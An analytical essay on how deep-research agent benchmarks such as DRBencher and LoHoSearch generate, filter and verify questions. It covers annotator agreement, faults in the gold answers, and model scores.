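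When the answer is a list, more than one item can fit, but the writer has to be sure that the gold list is complete. This is generally as hard as showing that a single answer is unique, because both require showing that nothing else fits. The World Bank question avoids the problem by limiting the candidates to countries in one database, so a program can test every row. A writer can do the same in a parallel-constraint question by naming a finite list of candidates, though this also tells the agent where to look.

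DeepSearchQA had three reviewers research each question without seeing the gold answer. When a reviewer's answer differed from the gold answer, the team decided whether the gold answer was wrong, the reviewer was wrong or the question was ambiguous, and removed ambiguous questions. DeepSynth uses a simpler rule and removes a question whenever the answers differ. DeepSearchQA's method keeps good questions that one reviewer got wrong, but it depends on the team judging each dispute correctly.

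Gupta and colleagues calculate F1 for each question and then average, so a long list doesn't count for more than a short one. An agent that lists the eight planets and adds Pluto has precision of 8/9 and full recall, for an F1 of 94%, but the answer isn't fully correct. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent had the highest average F1 in their January 2026 paper, 81.9, and answered 66.1% of the questions fully correctly. On 10.3% of questions it found every correct item but added wrong ones, and on about 14% it found only some of the correct items, so including too much and stopping too early were both common.

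*WideSearch* requires a whole table, with several facts about each item, and gives partial credit for the parts that are right. Even an accurate agent is very unlikely to get a large table entirely right. If an agent fills in 20 rows of five cells and gets each cell right 98% of the time, independently, it gets a given row right about 90% of the time but the whole table only 13% of the time. Partial credit distinguishes this agent from one that gets every cell wrong. Such a benchmark may not need many questions. Shi and colleagues found that three WideSearch tasks were enough to reproduce the ranking of 16 combinations of model and program almost exactly.

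### What a closed answer leaves out

A researcher who finds a correlation between air quality and pneumonia deaths still has to interpret it. Regions with bad air may also have older or poorer populations, and deciding whether that explains the pattern is a large part of the research. A DeepSynth question can test whether an agent computes the correlation correctly, but not how well the agent discusses it. To make the answer exact, a question may also have to prescribe the method. One question asks for the five most important airports for Qatar Airways and specifies the PageRank formula, so the agent doesn't have to decide what "important" means.

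Paul and colleagues accept this objection. They say that open answers with arguments and citations might suit their questions better, but that they restricted the form so that answers could be verified. That decision is reasonable, given how much the marking method affects even their short numerical answers. But it means a high score would show that an agent can carry out an analysis, not that it can choose a worthwhile one.

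Two benchmarks from August and September 2026 keep the task open-ended and instead break the grading into small parts. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (Wang et al.) uses GPT-5.5 to turn simple questions into 500 research tasks. In each round, the model explores the current question, records what it found as a graph of research steps, and uses unexplored leads to write a harder question. It stops when the graph hasn't changed for two rounds. A finished task has about 21 steps and 105 checkpoints, which are individual facts or conclusions that a good report should contain.

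A report's score is Σ *w<sub>v</sub>s<sub>v</sub>*, where *s<sub>v</sub>* is the share of step *v*'s checkpoints that the report meets and *w<sub>v</sub>* is the step's weight. Steps that support more conclusions have more weight, so if one piece of evidence supports two conclusions, the evidence gets half the total weight and each conclusion gets a quarter. The report doesn't have to follow GPT-5.5's path, but it gets no credit for a valuable finding that GPT-5.5 didn't make.

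People reviewed 100 of the tasks and rated the graph correct and the checkpoints verifiable in all of them. Such a uniform result is hard to interpret, because approving 105 checkpoints is much easier than producing them independently, and DeepSynth's second annotators disagreed with the first on about 8% of far shorter answers. *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues), a separate benchmark despite the name, uses existing survey papers to test how well agents write surveys. This bases the marking on human work, but it requires a good survey on each topic.

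In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) object that a single short answer is a poor match for real work, which usually ends in a document. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks that require an agent to research a topic on the live web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slideshow. One task is to make slides on the history of video games for 12-year-olds, with a source and a picture for each section. Writing each task and its marking program took 9 to 18 hours, up to three times as long as writing a DeepSynth question.

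The best agent fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks, although its partial scores ranged from about 35% to 70%. Gill and colleagues found that many of the partly successful documents were unusable. But the marking is less certain than for a closed answer, since their marking programs agreed with an expert on 82% of the individual checks they sampled. The video-game slideshow has 22 checks, so if a program wrongly failed only 5% of what an agent had done properly, a perfect slideshow would pass them all about a third of the time.

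## DRBencher: questions that need both searching and calculation

DeepSynth's writers spent about 5.5 hours on each question because they found the data, did the analysis and recorded the result themselves. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) describes a program from IBM that automates this work. The program takes numbers from databases, puts them into a formula and runs code to calculate the gold answer, so neither a person nor a language model has to supply it. It can also write new questions on demand, which leaves less time for answers to leak onto the web.

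The team used the program to generate 354 questions in biochemistry, finance, geophysics, history and computer security. Human checkers rejected 86 of them, even though code had calculated every gold answer.

### From Mount Fuji to a question

IBM's Lee and colleagues illustrate the process with the air pressure on Mount Fuji. The program first searches Wikidata for mountains that have numerical properties such as height. It keeps only fairly well-known ones, with at least 20 links from Wikidata to articles in Wikipedia's language editions and related sites. For each mountain, it also fetches up to 20 two-step paths through Wikidata's graph. One path might run from Mount Fuji to Shizuoka Prefecture and then to its capital.

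Next, the program chooses a formula that fits the available properties. The one for air pressure is

*P* = *P*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*Mgh*/*RT*</sup>,

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the pressure at sea level, *M* the molar mass of air, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *h* the height, *R* the gas constant and *T* the temperature. Only *h* comes from Wikidata. With a height of 3,776 meters, a temperature of 15 °C and standard values for the rest, the answer is about 64.8 kilopascals, a little under two-thirds of the pressure at sea level.

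A language model writes the clues only after that. It turns each path into one fact about the mountain, choosing unusual facts over generic ones where possible. Each fact has to match its path, and a Wikipedia article has to support it. The program needs at least three such facts from three different paths. The model then combines them into a question that leaves out the mountain's name. With clues chosen here for illustration, the question might describe a volcano that stands on the border of two prefectures, last erupted in 1707 and appears in a famous series of woodblock prints. It would then ask for the air pressure at the summit. A solver has to identify Mount Fuji, look up its height and calculate the pressure from it.

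The question also has to state the temperature. At 0 °C the same formula gives 63.2 kilopascals, which is 2.4% lower, and the team's scoring allows an error of only 2%, except for history answers, which have to match exactly. An agent that assumed 0 °C would be marked wrong even if it did everything else right.

How large an input error a 2% margin allows depends on the formula. Pressure changes slowly with height, so any height between about 3,610 and 3,945 meters gives an acceptable answer for Mount Fuji. An agent that mistook it for Aoraki / Mount Cook in New Zealand, which is 3,724 meters high, would still give an acceptable answer. Another of the program's formulas, for gravity at a planet's surface, divides by the square of the radius, so a 2% error in the radius causes an error of about 4% in the answer.

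### The automatic checks and filters

The program checks each draft in three ways. It reruns the code to see whether it gets the same answer, makes sure that neither the entity's name nor the answer appears in the question, and discards questions that it finds ambiguous. Rerunning the code catches mix-ups between questions and answers but not a wrong height, because both runs use the same height.

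The questions then go through two difficulty filters, both using gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model that also writes the questions. In the closed-book test, the model attempts each question ten times without tools. In the other, it gets ten attempts of up to 200 steps each, with a browser, a Python interpreter and specialized databases. A question is dropped if the model answers correctly, within a 5% margin of error, in at least half of its attempts in either test.

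This rule is milder than K-BrowseComp's, which required two models to fail. If gpt-oss-120b has a 40% chance of solving a question on each attempt with tools, the question has a 63% chance of passing under this rule. If the model's chance is 80%, the question's chance of passing is under 1%. Keeping some questions that the model can solve helps because each correct attempt suggests that the gold answer can be reached from the question.

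Like K-BrowseComp's filter, these filters probably raised the share of faulty questions, which make up 24% of the final set. If the filters removed half of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones, only 14% of the original pool was faulty.

Using one model throughout can also hide errors. If gpt-oss-120b misreads a database label when it writes a question, it may misread the clue in the same way when it tries to answer, so the error goes undetected. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using several models in future. They also warn that questions that are hard for gpt-oss-120b may be easier for a model with different strengths.

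Finally, a diversity filter removes near-duplicates. It links any two questions that are too similar in meaning, then repeatedly removes the question with the most links until no links remain. If question A resembles both B and C, but B and C don't resemble each other, the filter removes A and keeps the other two.

The team compared samples of 198 questions from DRBencher, BrowseComp-Plus and two sets of mathematics and science questions. DRBencher's questions differed most from one another in meaning but also repeated the most wording. The difference in meaning doesn't show that the questions within each field are varied, because a set that covers both proteins and company accounts will score well on this measure anyway.

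### An index of complexity

The team wanted a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model's performance. Their complexity index is

*CCI* = *E* + *P*,

where *E* is the number of entities the solver has to identify and *P* is the number of properties to look up. One of their questions uses the height of the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, to work out how a pendulum clock drifts. It has one entity and one property, so its index is 2. A question about the population density of Los Ángeles, a city in Chile, has an index of 3 because it needs both population and area.

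The team tested six models on the 268 questions that passed human review. Average accuracy fell as the index rose.

| Index | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 137 | 18.8% |
| 3 | 54 | 11.1% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 7.4% |

The trend is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. The rank correlation between the index and accuracy is −0.22, where −1 would mean a higher index always went with lower accuracy. Part of the trend comes from the mix of fields, since security questions are the hardest and tend to have a high index. The next table shows each field separately.

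| Field | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 34.7% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Finance | 6.0% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Geophysics | 13.9% | 31.5% | 11.1% |
| History | 37.5% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Security | 5.6% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

If every level of the index had the same mix of fields as the whole set, the averages would be about 19%, 14% and 10%, so the decline is real but a little smaller than it looks. The middle figure is uncertain because it relies on only three geophysics questions.

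Within finance, the index makes almost no difference. It counts the Zugspitze's height and an obscure entry in a company's accounts as one property each, although the height is much easier to find. It also doesn't measure how hard the clues are to follow. A question writer can calculate the index before any model attempts the question, but can't use it to compare questions from different fields.

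### What people found wrong with 86 questions

Seven annotators, each with more than five years' experience in work such as evaluating question-answering systems, reviewed the questions. For each question they saw the text, the gold answer, the steps for identifying the entity and finding its properties, the code, and the Wikipedia articles that supported the clues. They judged whether the clues led to the right entity and whether the question was clear and free of false descriptions. If they marked a question incorrect, they had to explain why. The paper's first author then reviewed their judgments and made the final decisions, accepting 268 of the 354 questions, or 76%.

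| Fault | Biochem. | Finance | Geophysics | History | Security | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated or wrong database value | 2 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| Ambiguous or fits several entities | 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 24 |
| Model invented or overstated a fact | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Wrong entity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Property assigned to the wrong entity in a path | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
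| Faulty questions | 16 | 35 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 86 |
| Questions reviewed | 53 | 104 | 76 | 73 | 48 | 354 |

The smallest group shows how a false clue can come from true facts. Wikidata records that Nufenen Pass, in Switzerland, lies in the Lepontine Alps, and that the Lepontine Alps share a boundary with the Uri Alps. The question leaves out the middle step, so its clue is that the pass itself shares a boundary with the Uri Alps. The same mistake would turn "Anna lives in France, which borders Spain" into "Anna borders Spain". An automatic check can easily miss this, because every name in the clue is on the path.

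The seven invented or overstated facts in biochemistry arose because the model rewrote the Wikidata property "found in taxon" as "produced by". The property records only that a compound has been detected in an organism, which may not make the compound itself. In a geophysics question, the model described two unrelated capes as "twin headlands".

The 24 ambiguous questions had all passed the automatic ambiguity check. Three true facts about an entity may not identify it uniquely, particularly if it is one of many similar companies or software flaws. A program could search the graph for other entities that fit every clue. The annotators, like the BrowseComp-Plus students, started from the intended answer, so 24 is probably an undercount.

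### Why 76% agreement isn't much agreement

Two annotators were supposed to judge each question, but only 159 of the 354 questions have two judgments. The annotators agreed on 121 of these, or 76.1%. The other 195 questions relied on at most one annotator, plus the first author.

Two people who mark most questions correct will often agree even if they judge at random. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), a guide to the method, begins with the case that applies here, in which two observers choose between two labels. Leaving out a small correction for sample size,

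*α* = (*A*<sub>o</sub> − *A*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>e</sub>),

where *A*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *A*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose that each annotator rejects 22% of the questions, which is within the range of 20 to 25% that the team gives for errors. By chance, both would accept a question 0.78 × 0.78 = 61% of the time and both would reject it 0.22 × 0.22 = 5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.66, and

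*α* = (0.76 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.30,

which matches the published figure.

The same assumption gives a rough idea of how the 159 pairs of judgments were divided.

| Verdicts | Expected by chance | Actual, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 97 | 105 |
| One accepts, one rejects | 55 | 38 |
| Both reject | 8 | 16 |

About 54 questions were rejected by at least one annotator, but only about 16 were rejected by both. When one annotator rejected a question, the other did too a little less than half the time. Overall agreement was higher, at 76%, because most of it came from questions that neither annotator rejected.

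By Krippendorff's usual standard, labels with an alpha below 0.667 aren't reliable enough to use without further review. Lee and colleagues argue that an alpha of 0.30 is typical when people look for uncommon errors, and that a handful of borderline decisions can change it substantially. The rarity of errors explains only part of the low alpha. If the annotators had rejected half of the questions, the same 76% agreement would have given 0.52, which is still below 0.667. Settling five of the 38 disagreements would have raised alpha to about 0.40, but reaching 0.667 would have taken about 20.

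The team also points out that most disagreements were matters of judgment: 33 of the 38 involved an invented fact, an ambiguity or both, and only four involved outdated data. In biochemistry, where alpha was 0.10, annotators disagreed about, for example, whether a compound is "naturally sourced" from a plant. This explains the low alpha but doesn't make the labels more reliable, because a benchmark needs someone to decide whether such a clue is true. An expert in biochemistry might have settled many of these cases.

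The first author's review is a reasonable response to so much disagreement. Alpha describes the annotators' separate judgments. The final list may be much better, but nobody measured how reliable the final decisions are. The paper calls the review third-party adjudication, although the first author helped to build the program. A stricter or more lenient judge could have reached a very different total. Among the 159 questions with two judgments, dropping every question that either annotator rejected would leave about 66%, while dropping only those that both rejected would leave about 90%. If a second adjudicator independently reviewed a sample, the results would show how much the published 76% depends on one person.

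### Naming the entity but missing the number

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models, named the right entity 86% of the time but gave the right answer only 20%. The team attributed 64% of the model's 214 failures to wrong property values, 15% to calculation errors and 14% to the wrong entity. They could not tell whether the remaining 7% came from the value or the formula.

The models were apparently answering from memory, so this is probably not a failure of searching. They were prompted to think step by step, name the entity and give a number. Neither the prompt nor the list of settings mentions a search tool or code interpreter. Without a browser, a model can recognize a company from three clues but has no way to look up a figure in its accounts.

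Average results for the six models support this explanation.

| Field | Named the entity | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 86.8% | 5.6% |
| Security | 82.1% | 1.6% |
| History | 76.9% | 25.1% |
| Geophysics | 66.2% | 14.4% |
| Biochemistry | 64.0% | 21.9% |

The models were best at naming companies and security-related entities, but gave the fewest correct answers about them. Those answers depend on values from company filings and databases of software flaws, which a model is unlikely to have memorized. Dates and the properties of common molecules appear in many more places. The ranking of the models also fits this explanation. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025, scored 17.9%, and the difference between its score and Claude Opus 4.6's could be due to chance. A test of research with tools would probably have separated them more clearly.

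The 20% is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent with a browser would do. If Claude Opus 4.6 had found every property value it missed, and made no other mistakes on those questions, it would have scored about 71%. The tool-using filter is better evidence that the questions are hard to research, because gpt-oss-120b had a browser and still failed at least six of its ten attempts on every question that remained. But faults in the questions may have caused some of those failures.

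### A correct calculation with an old number

Code guarantees that a gold answer follows from its inputs, but the answer is true only if those inputs are true and the formula suits the situation. The Mount Fuji formula, for instance, assumes that the air is the same temperature at every height. Air usually gets colder higher up, and the standard formula that accounts for this gives about 63.5 kilopascals instead of 64.8. A writer can avoid the problem by telling the solver which formula to use.

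Outdated numbers are harder to avoid. Suppose a company has $400 million in revenue and 2,000 employees, and a question asks for its revenue per employee. The code correctly returns $200,000. A year later, revenue is $440 million with the same number of employees, so an agent that finds the latest report correctly calculates $220,000. The benchmark marks this answer wrong but accepts $200,000 from an agent that happens to find the old report.

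Outdated or wrong database values account for 30 of DRBencher's 86 faulty questions. Of those 30, 22 are in finance, where values can change every quarter. Such errors affected only eight of 250 questions outside finance. Some of the financial answers may have been correct when the program generated them but outdated by the time people checked them.

The automatic checks do little to prevent this. The program checks the clues against Wikipedia, but not the values that go into the formula. The difficulty filter can even help keep a question with an outdated answer, because it counts a response based on the current value as a failure if the result differs from the gold answer by more than 5%.

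Lee and colleagues also report that 84% of the questions (298 of 354) are valid "excluding stale data", but they count the 30 questions with outdated or wrong values as valid. Leaving those questions out gives 83% (268 of 324). The 84% measures how well the program writes questions, not how many of its gold answers an agent should match.

Adding a date, as the FRAMES team did, would fix many of these questions, although a company can still correct its accounts later. If the database value was never true, a date doesn't help, and someone has to compare the value with another source before the code runs.

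## LoHoSearch: using seven million Wikipedia entities to make questions harder

Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan built LoHoSearch with a program that counts how many entities in English Wikipedia fit each clue. The program then picks clues that each fit many entities but together fit only one. DRBencher's program, by contrast, gathers three true facts about an entity without counting how many other entities share them. Zhao's team released 544 questions in June 2026, and no model they tested answered more than 35% correctly.

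After BrowseComp scores passed 90%, Zhao and colleagues concluded that people can't make such questions much harder, and they based LoHoSearch on that argument. They call this limit a difficulty ceiling and give two reasons for it. First, people write about things they have heard of, which tend to be well known and closely linked, so an agent reaches them in a few steps. Second, people can't see how many candidates a clue leaves open. Someone who describes an album by what its producer studied at university doesn't know whether the clue fits three albums or three hundred.

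A question can be hard because each clue fits many candidates, because many conditions have to hold at once, or because the chain of steps to the answer is long. LoHoSearch concentrates on the first two, which it calls the size of the search space and structural complexity, because writers can already lengthen a chain, as MuSiQue's builders did.

### Counting the candidates for a clue

The program starts from a copy of English Wikipedia. Each article is an entity, and each link in an article's text is an edge pointing to another article. This gives about 7.62 million entities and 265 million edges, or 35 links per article. Wikidata supplies each entity's type, such as "album" or "lighthouse". An entity's popularity is the number of articles that link to it. Every entity in a question must have low popularity and an article of moderate length, so that a model can't easily guess it.

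If the article on *A* links to the article on *B*, the search space of that relation is

*S*(*A* → *B*) = {*e* : type(*e*) = type(*A*) and *e* links to *B*}.

Suppose the article on the Port Ansel lighthouse links to the engineer who built it. The search space is every lighthouse whose article links to that engineer. If there are 12, an agent that has identified the engineer still has 12 lighthouses to check. The article on the engineer's school may also link to the engineer, but the school isn't in the search space because it isn't a lighthouse.

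The measure is rough because Wikipedia's links don't have labels showing how two articles are related. The program counts both an article about a lighthouse the engineer built and one about a lighthouse the engineer criticized. Once the question includes the word "built", fewer candidates remain than the program counted.

### Three clues, each of them needed

About half of the questions have a tree structure, with the answer as the root. The program picks three entities that the answer's article links to. Each of these relations must have a search space larger than three. The three relations together must rule out every candidate except the answer, and any two must leave at least one other candidate.

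Take three clues *X*, *Y* and *Z*, with these candidates:

| Clue | Candidates |
|---|---|
| *X* | a, b, c, d |
| *Y* | a, b, e, f |
| *Z* | a, c, e, g |

Only a appears in all three rows. Every clue is necessary, because a and b both fit without *Z*, a and c fit without *Y*, and a and e fit without *X*. The writer of the XGBoost question had to delete clues one at a time and judge what else might fit, while this program can look up what else fits. Each row has four candidates, the fewest the rule allows.

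The question doesn't name *X*, *Y* or *Z* either. The program describes each of them by one or two links to further entities, the leaves of the tree. These links must also have search spaces larger than three, and each description must fit at least one entity besides the intended one, so that the solver can't identify any of the three from its description alone. Zhao and colleagues call these extra entities pseudo-candidates.

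Pseudo-candidates can create a second answer. Suppose the description of *X* also fits a pseudo-candidate, *X*′, and that e links to *X*′. Since e also links to *Y* and *Z*, it meets every condition in the question. The program therefore rejects a pseudo-candidate if any item links to it and to both of the other intermediate entities. *X*′ would be acceptable if only g, h, i and j linked to it, because none of them links to both *Y* and *Z*.

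As the team describes it, though, this rule replaces only one entity at a time. Suppose *Y* also has a pseudo-candidate *Y*′, and g, k, l and m link to it. None of them links to both *X* and *Z*, so *Y*′ passes too. But g links to *X*′, *Y*′ and *Z*, so it is a second answer that the rule misses. If each of the three entities has one pseudo-candidate, there are eight possible combinations, and the rule covers only four.

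In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) closed this gap when they adapted LoHoSearch's necessity check to write questions from Wikidata. Each time they replace a name with a description, they search the database for every answer that fits the whole question, letting all the hidden entities vary. They keep the new version only if it has exactly one answer and removing any of the new conditions would allow another.

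### Questions with loops

In the other 262 questions, the entities also link to one another. The program starts from an obscure answer and adds entities until it has ten. At each step it gives priority to the entity with the most links to those already chosen, and among those links, to ones with large search spaces. These questions average 12.5 links. A tree connects ten entities with nine links, so the extra three or four create loops.

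One question of this type asks for a person who toured with a musical group and has performed at the same recurring event as the group. The person also recorded a comedy album at a second event, where the group was later a guest of honor. The answer is the comedian Joseph Scrimshaw. The solver needs the group to identify the event and the event to identify the group, so they have to test guesses about one against the other. In a tree-shaped question, they could work on each clue separately and compare the results at the end.

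The loops also require a different uniqueness check. The program searches the whole graph for another set of entities with the same types and the same links between them. It fills one position at a time with an entity that has the right type and the required links. When nothing fits, it backtracks, which means it returns to an earlier choice and changes it. If the search ends without finding another set, the answer is unique in the graph.

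This check is stricter than the one for trees because it treats every entity as unknown. The check for trees treats the leaves as known, even though the finished question describes them without naming them. There must also be enough other entities of the same type as the answer that have links to all the same types of neighbor. Otherwise an agent could find the answer just by going through the possible types.

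### From links to words

The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 turns the links into a question. For each link, it reads the article containing the link and writes a vague description of the relation. For a leaf, it adds one or two other facts. The program then tests whether a search engine can find the relation directly or a model can infer it. It repeats the test on all the relations of each entity together, since clues that are vague separately can identify the entity when combined.

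After DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the full question, one check compares it with the original links to make sure nothing is missing, added or distorted. In another check, an agent searches the web to confirm that the gold answer meets every condition.

A finished tree question asks for an album that meets three conditions. It includes singles from an earlier album by a group formed on a reality show, and that earlier album has "a solo song by a person (Person D) who has one child". One track on the later album is by a writer who shares a name with the winner of a certain award. Other tracks are by a producer who studied a subject that historically had three main methods (social work). The answer is *The Best of No Angels*, by a German pop group.

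The clue about the award winner shows what can happen when links have no labels. Wikipedia often links an article about one person to an article about a namesake, so that readers can find the right one. The program probably treated such a link as a relation between the two people. The clue is true, but no one would consider it a fact about the album.

The facts that the model adds can also undo the program's earlier necessity check. The question gives the years when the reality show aired, which match the German series *Popstars*. Only a few groups came out of that series, so a solver who recognizes it can go through their albums and may need the other two conditions only to confirm the answer. One of the added facts could also go out of date if Person D has another child.

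### What human reviewers could confirm

Next, the team had several agents of different strengths attempt each question. The team dropped a question if any agent found an answer that met all the conditions but differed from the gold answer. A separate difficulty filter removed questions that an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly in several attempts.

Professional annotators then reviewed what was left. The published percentages fit a total of 556 questions.

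| Decision | Share | Questions, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 75.5% | 420 |
| Accepted after minor rewording | 22.3% | 124 |
| Discarded | 2.2% | 12 |

DRBencher's reviewers rejected 24% of its questions, but that figure and LoHoSearch's measure different things. LoHoSearch's annotators could confirm a unique answer for only 70.8% of the accepted questions, or about 385. The team kept the other 159 or so after a thorough search found no second answer. Requiring confirmation would have removed about 31% of the questions that reached the annotators.

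LoHoSearch's method makes it hard to confirm that an answer is unique. A checker needs a complete list of candidates for only one clue, because every possible answer must be on that list. If a clue says that an album came out on a label that released nine albums, the checker can go through all nine. But LoHoSearch's program selects clues with large search spaces and describes the label instead of naming it, so the checker rarely has a short list to start from.

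A search that finds no second answer is evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find one. Suppose 10% of questions have a second answer and a thorough search finds it half the time. About 5% of the questions where the search found nothing would still have a second answer. The true chance of success may be lower than half, since a second answer has to be found from the same vague clues as the first.

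Agents aren't yet a reliable substitute for the annotators. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested agents on finding every matching item in document collections about law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, had an F1 score of 64.4%. Agents running in OpenAI's Codex program rarely said their lists might be incomplete, even when they had looked at less than half of a collection. An agent's report that it found no other answer is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

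### One answer in the graph, several in the world

The graph checks prove only that no other entity in the graph has the required types and links, so something outside the candidate set could still fit the question. An album without a Wikipedia article isn't in the graph. An album whose article names the producer but doesn't link to the producer's article is in the graph but not in the candidate set.

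The program can also miss a candidate if Wikidata gives it a different type. No Angels, for example, had a second hits collection, *Very Best of No Angels*, in 2008. If Wikidata listed one collection as an "album" and the other as a "compilation album", the program wouldn't compare them. A checker would have to read the credits of both to see whether the clues about the writer and the producer distinguish them.

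An example from Chenene and colleagues suggests that a description can fit one entity in a database but several in the real world. They start with the race held at the Circuit de Monaco in the 1986 Formula One season, then replace the circuit's name with a description, a street circuit used for auto racing. Under their rules, the description must fit only one race. But the 1986 season also included races on the streets of Detroit and Adelaide, so at least three races fit. If the example passed their check as written, Wikidata must have lacked a necessary fact about each of the other two circuits. They note that their guarantees apply only to their saved copy of the database.

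Such gaps caused serious problems in older question sets built from knowledge graphs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets and judged an average of 57% factually correct. One question asks which American actress is known for her work in a film in which she also starred. The only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan, although the description fits almost any American film actress. The researchers then built a new set from Wikidata and ran a database query to check each answer. In a sample of 300 questions from this set, 96% were accurate. Checking answers against the graph helps, but it can't find what the graph leaves out.

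LoHoSearch's later steps partly make up for this, because the agents and annotators searched the web as well as the graph. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the unconfirmed questions may still have answers outside the graph.

### Scores, and what the extra searching measures

The team tested 11 models. Two LLM judges with different instructions marked the answers, and the score is the average of their results. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

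| Model | Score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.74% | 48 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.99% | 35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.62% | 31 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.53% | 56 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.32% | 72 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.02% | 48 points |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking (Meituan) | 9.74% | 76 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.48% | 59 points |

Technical problems and safety refusals may have lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 13% of the time with a calibration error of 72 points, so its stated confidence was probably around 85% on a typical question. Some models didn't report their confidence in the required form, which makes these figures less certain.

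Faulty questions can't explain most of GPT-5.5's failures unless many of the questions that the annotators confirmed were faulty. Even if all of the roughly 159 unconfirmed questions were faulty and GPT-5.5 got every one of them wrong, it would still have answered only 49% of the confirmed questions correctly.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results are further evidence that the gold answers are sound. The model got 9.3% of the questions right on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts per question, it reached the gold answer on its own at least once for 38.3% of them. Choosing its most confident attempt for each question gave 24.6%, so its confidence was useful for choosing among its answers even though it was much too high.

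DeepSeek-V4-Flash used an average of 61 tool calls when it answered a LoHoSearch question correctly, compared with 35 for BrowseComp. The medians were 59 and 26. Its attempts were correct 10% of the time on LoHoSearch and 59% on BrowseComp. The LoHoSearch figures therefore come from the few questions that were easiest for it, and the difference in tool calls between typical questions is probably larger.

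Long searches can fill a model's memory, so LoHoSearch tests two remedies on the same model. One summarizes the work so far when the memory is 80% full. The other deletes all earlier search results and starts again from the question. The paper also tests having the model check that an answer meets every condition before submitting it.

| Method | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 58.84% | 10.02% |
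| Summarize | 63.90% | 11.31% |
| Delete and restart | 67.10% | 12.41% |
| Summarize and check | 67.81% | 15.35% |
| Delete, restart and check | 72.87% | 16.82% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these methods help much less on LoHoSearch, since the best combination gained 6.8 points there and 14 on BrowseComp. But the relative gain was larger on LoHoSearch, where the number of correct answers rose by 68%, compared with 24% on BrowseComp. On LoHoSearch, the check added about four points, more than either way of managing memory, so proposed answers remain fairly easy to check against the question even when they are very hard to find.

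The evidence that loops make questions harder is weaker. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered 11.89% of the tree questions (roughly 34 of 282) and 8.01% of those with loops (21 of 262). The team attributes the gap to the loops, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about 13% of the time. The questions with loops also involve two more entities on average, which may add as much difficulty as the loops do.

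All of these scores date from June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since, so the 34.74% may be well below what current models can do. 凤凰网's *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on Meituan's November model, lists a BrowseComp score of 91.9 but no LoHoSearch score.

### Would anyone ask this?

A person looking for the No Angels album would name the group or hum a song, not mention that one of its writers shares a name with an award winner. The *VibeSearchBench* paper, which introduces 200 search tasks from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, makes the same complaint about search benchmarks in general. It reports that agents score well on benchmarks while real users remain dissatisfied, and attributes this partly to questions that specify too much from the start, whereas people usually begin with a vague idea and refine it in conversation.

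LoHoSearch's wording is unnatural in another way, which probably makes the questions easier. Labels such as "Album A" and "Person D" show the agent which hidden entities exist and how they are connected. According to *Demystifying Deep Search*, most multi-hop benchmarks reveal the path to the answer in this way, so an agent can follow it without working it out. But the labels also make a question with ten unnamed entities readable and help a reviewer check whether every condition holds.

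The objection is fair if someone uses the score to predict whether people will like an agent. It matters less if the score is meant to measure whether an agent can track and eliminate many candidates over a long search. Lawyers who need a case that meets five conditions, or doctors who need a trial with a certain type of patient, depend on that ability, although they would name the conditions plainly. Researchers use odd questions partly because realistic ones are hard to make. In *DR Tulu 2*, a project on training research agents, Chen, Faria and colleagues write that making realistic tasks "beyond entity-centric web questions remains difficult". Questions about linked entities are common because programs can produce them in large numbers and check the answers.

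### Is there a human ceiling?

To support the claim that people write easier questions, Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden entities closest to the answer in LoHoSearch and BrowseComp. BrowseComp's were more popular, and their relations had smaller search spaces even when popularity was equal. But BrowseComp doesn't list its hidden entities, so the team took them from agents' successful searches and, where the agents had failed, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to reconstruct them from the question and answer. The comparison also uses Wikipedia's links, so it presumably leaves out hidden entities without an article, such as a forum user or a local shop, which may be the most obscure ones that BrowseComp's writers used.

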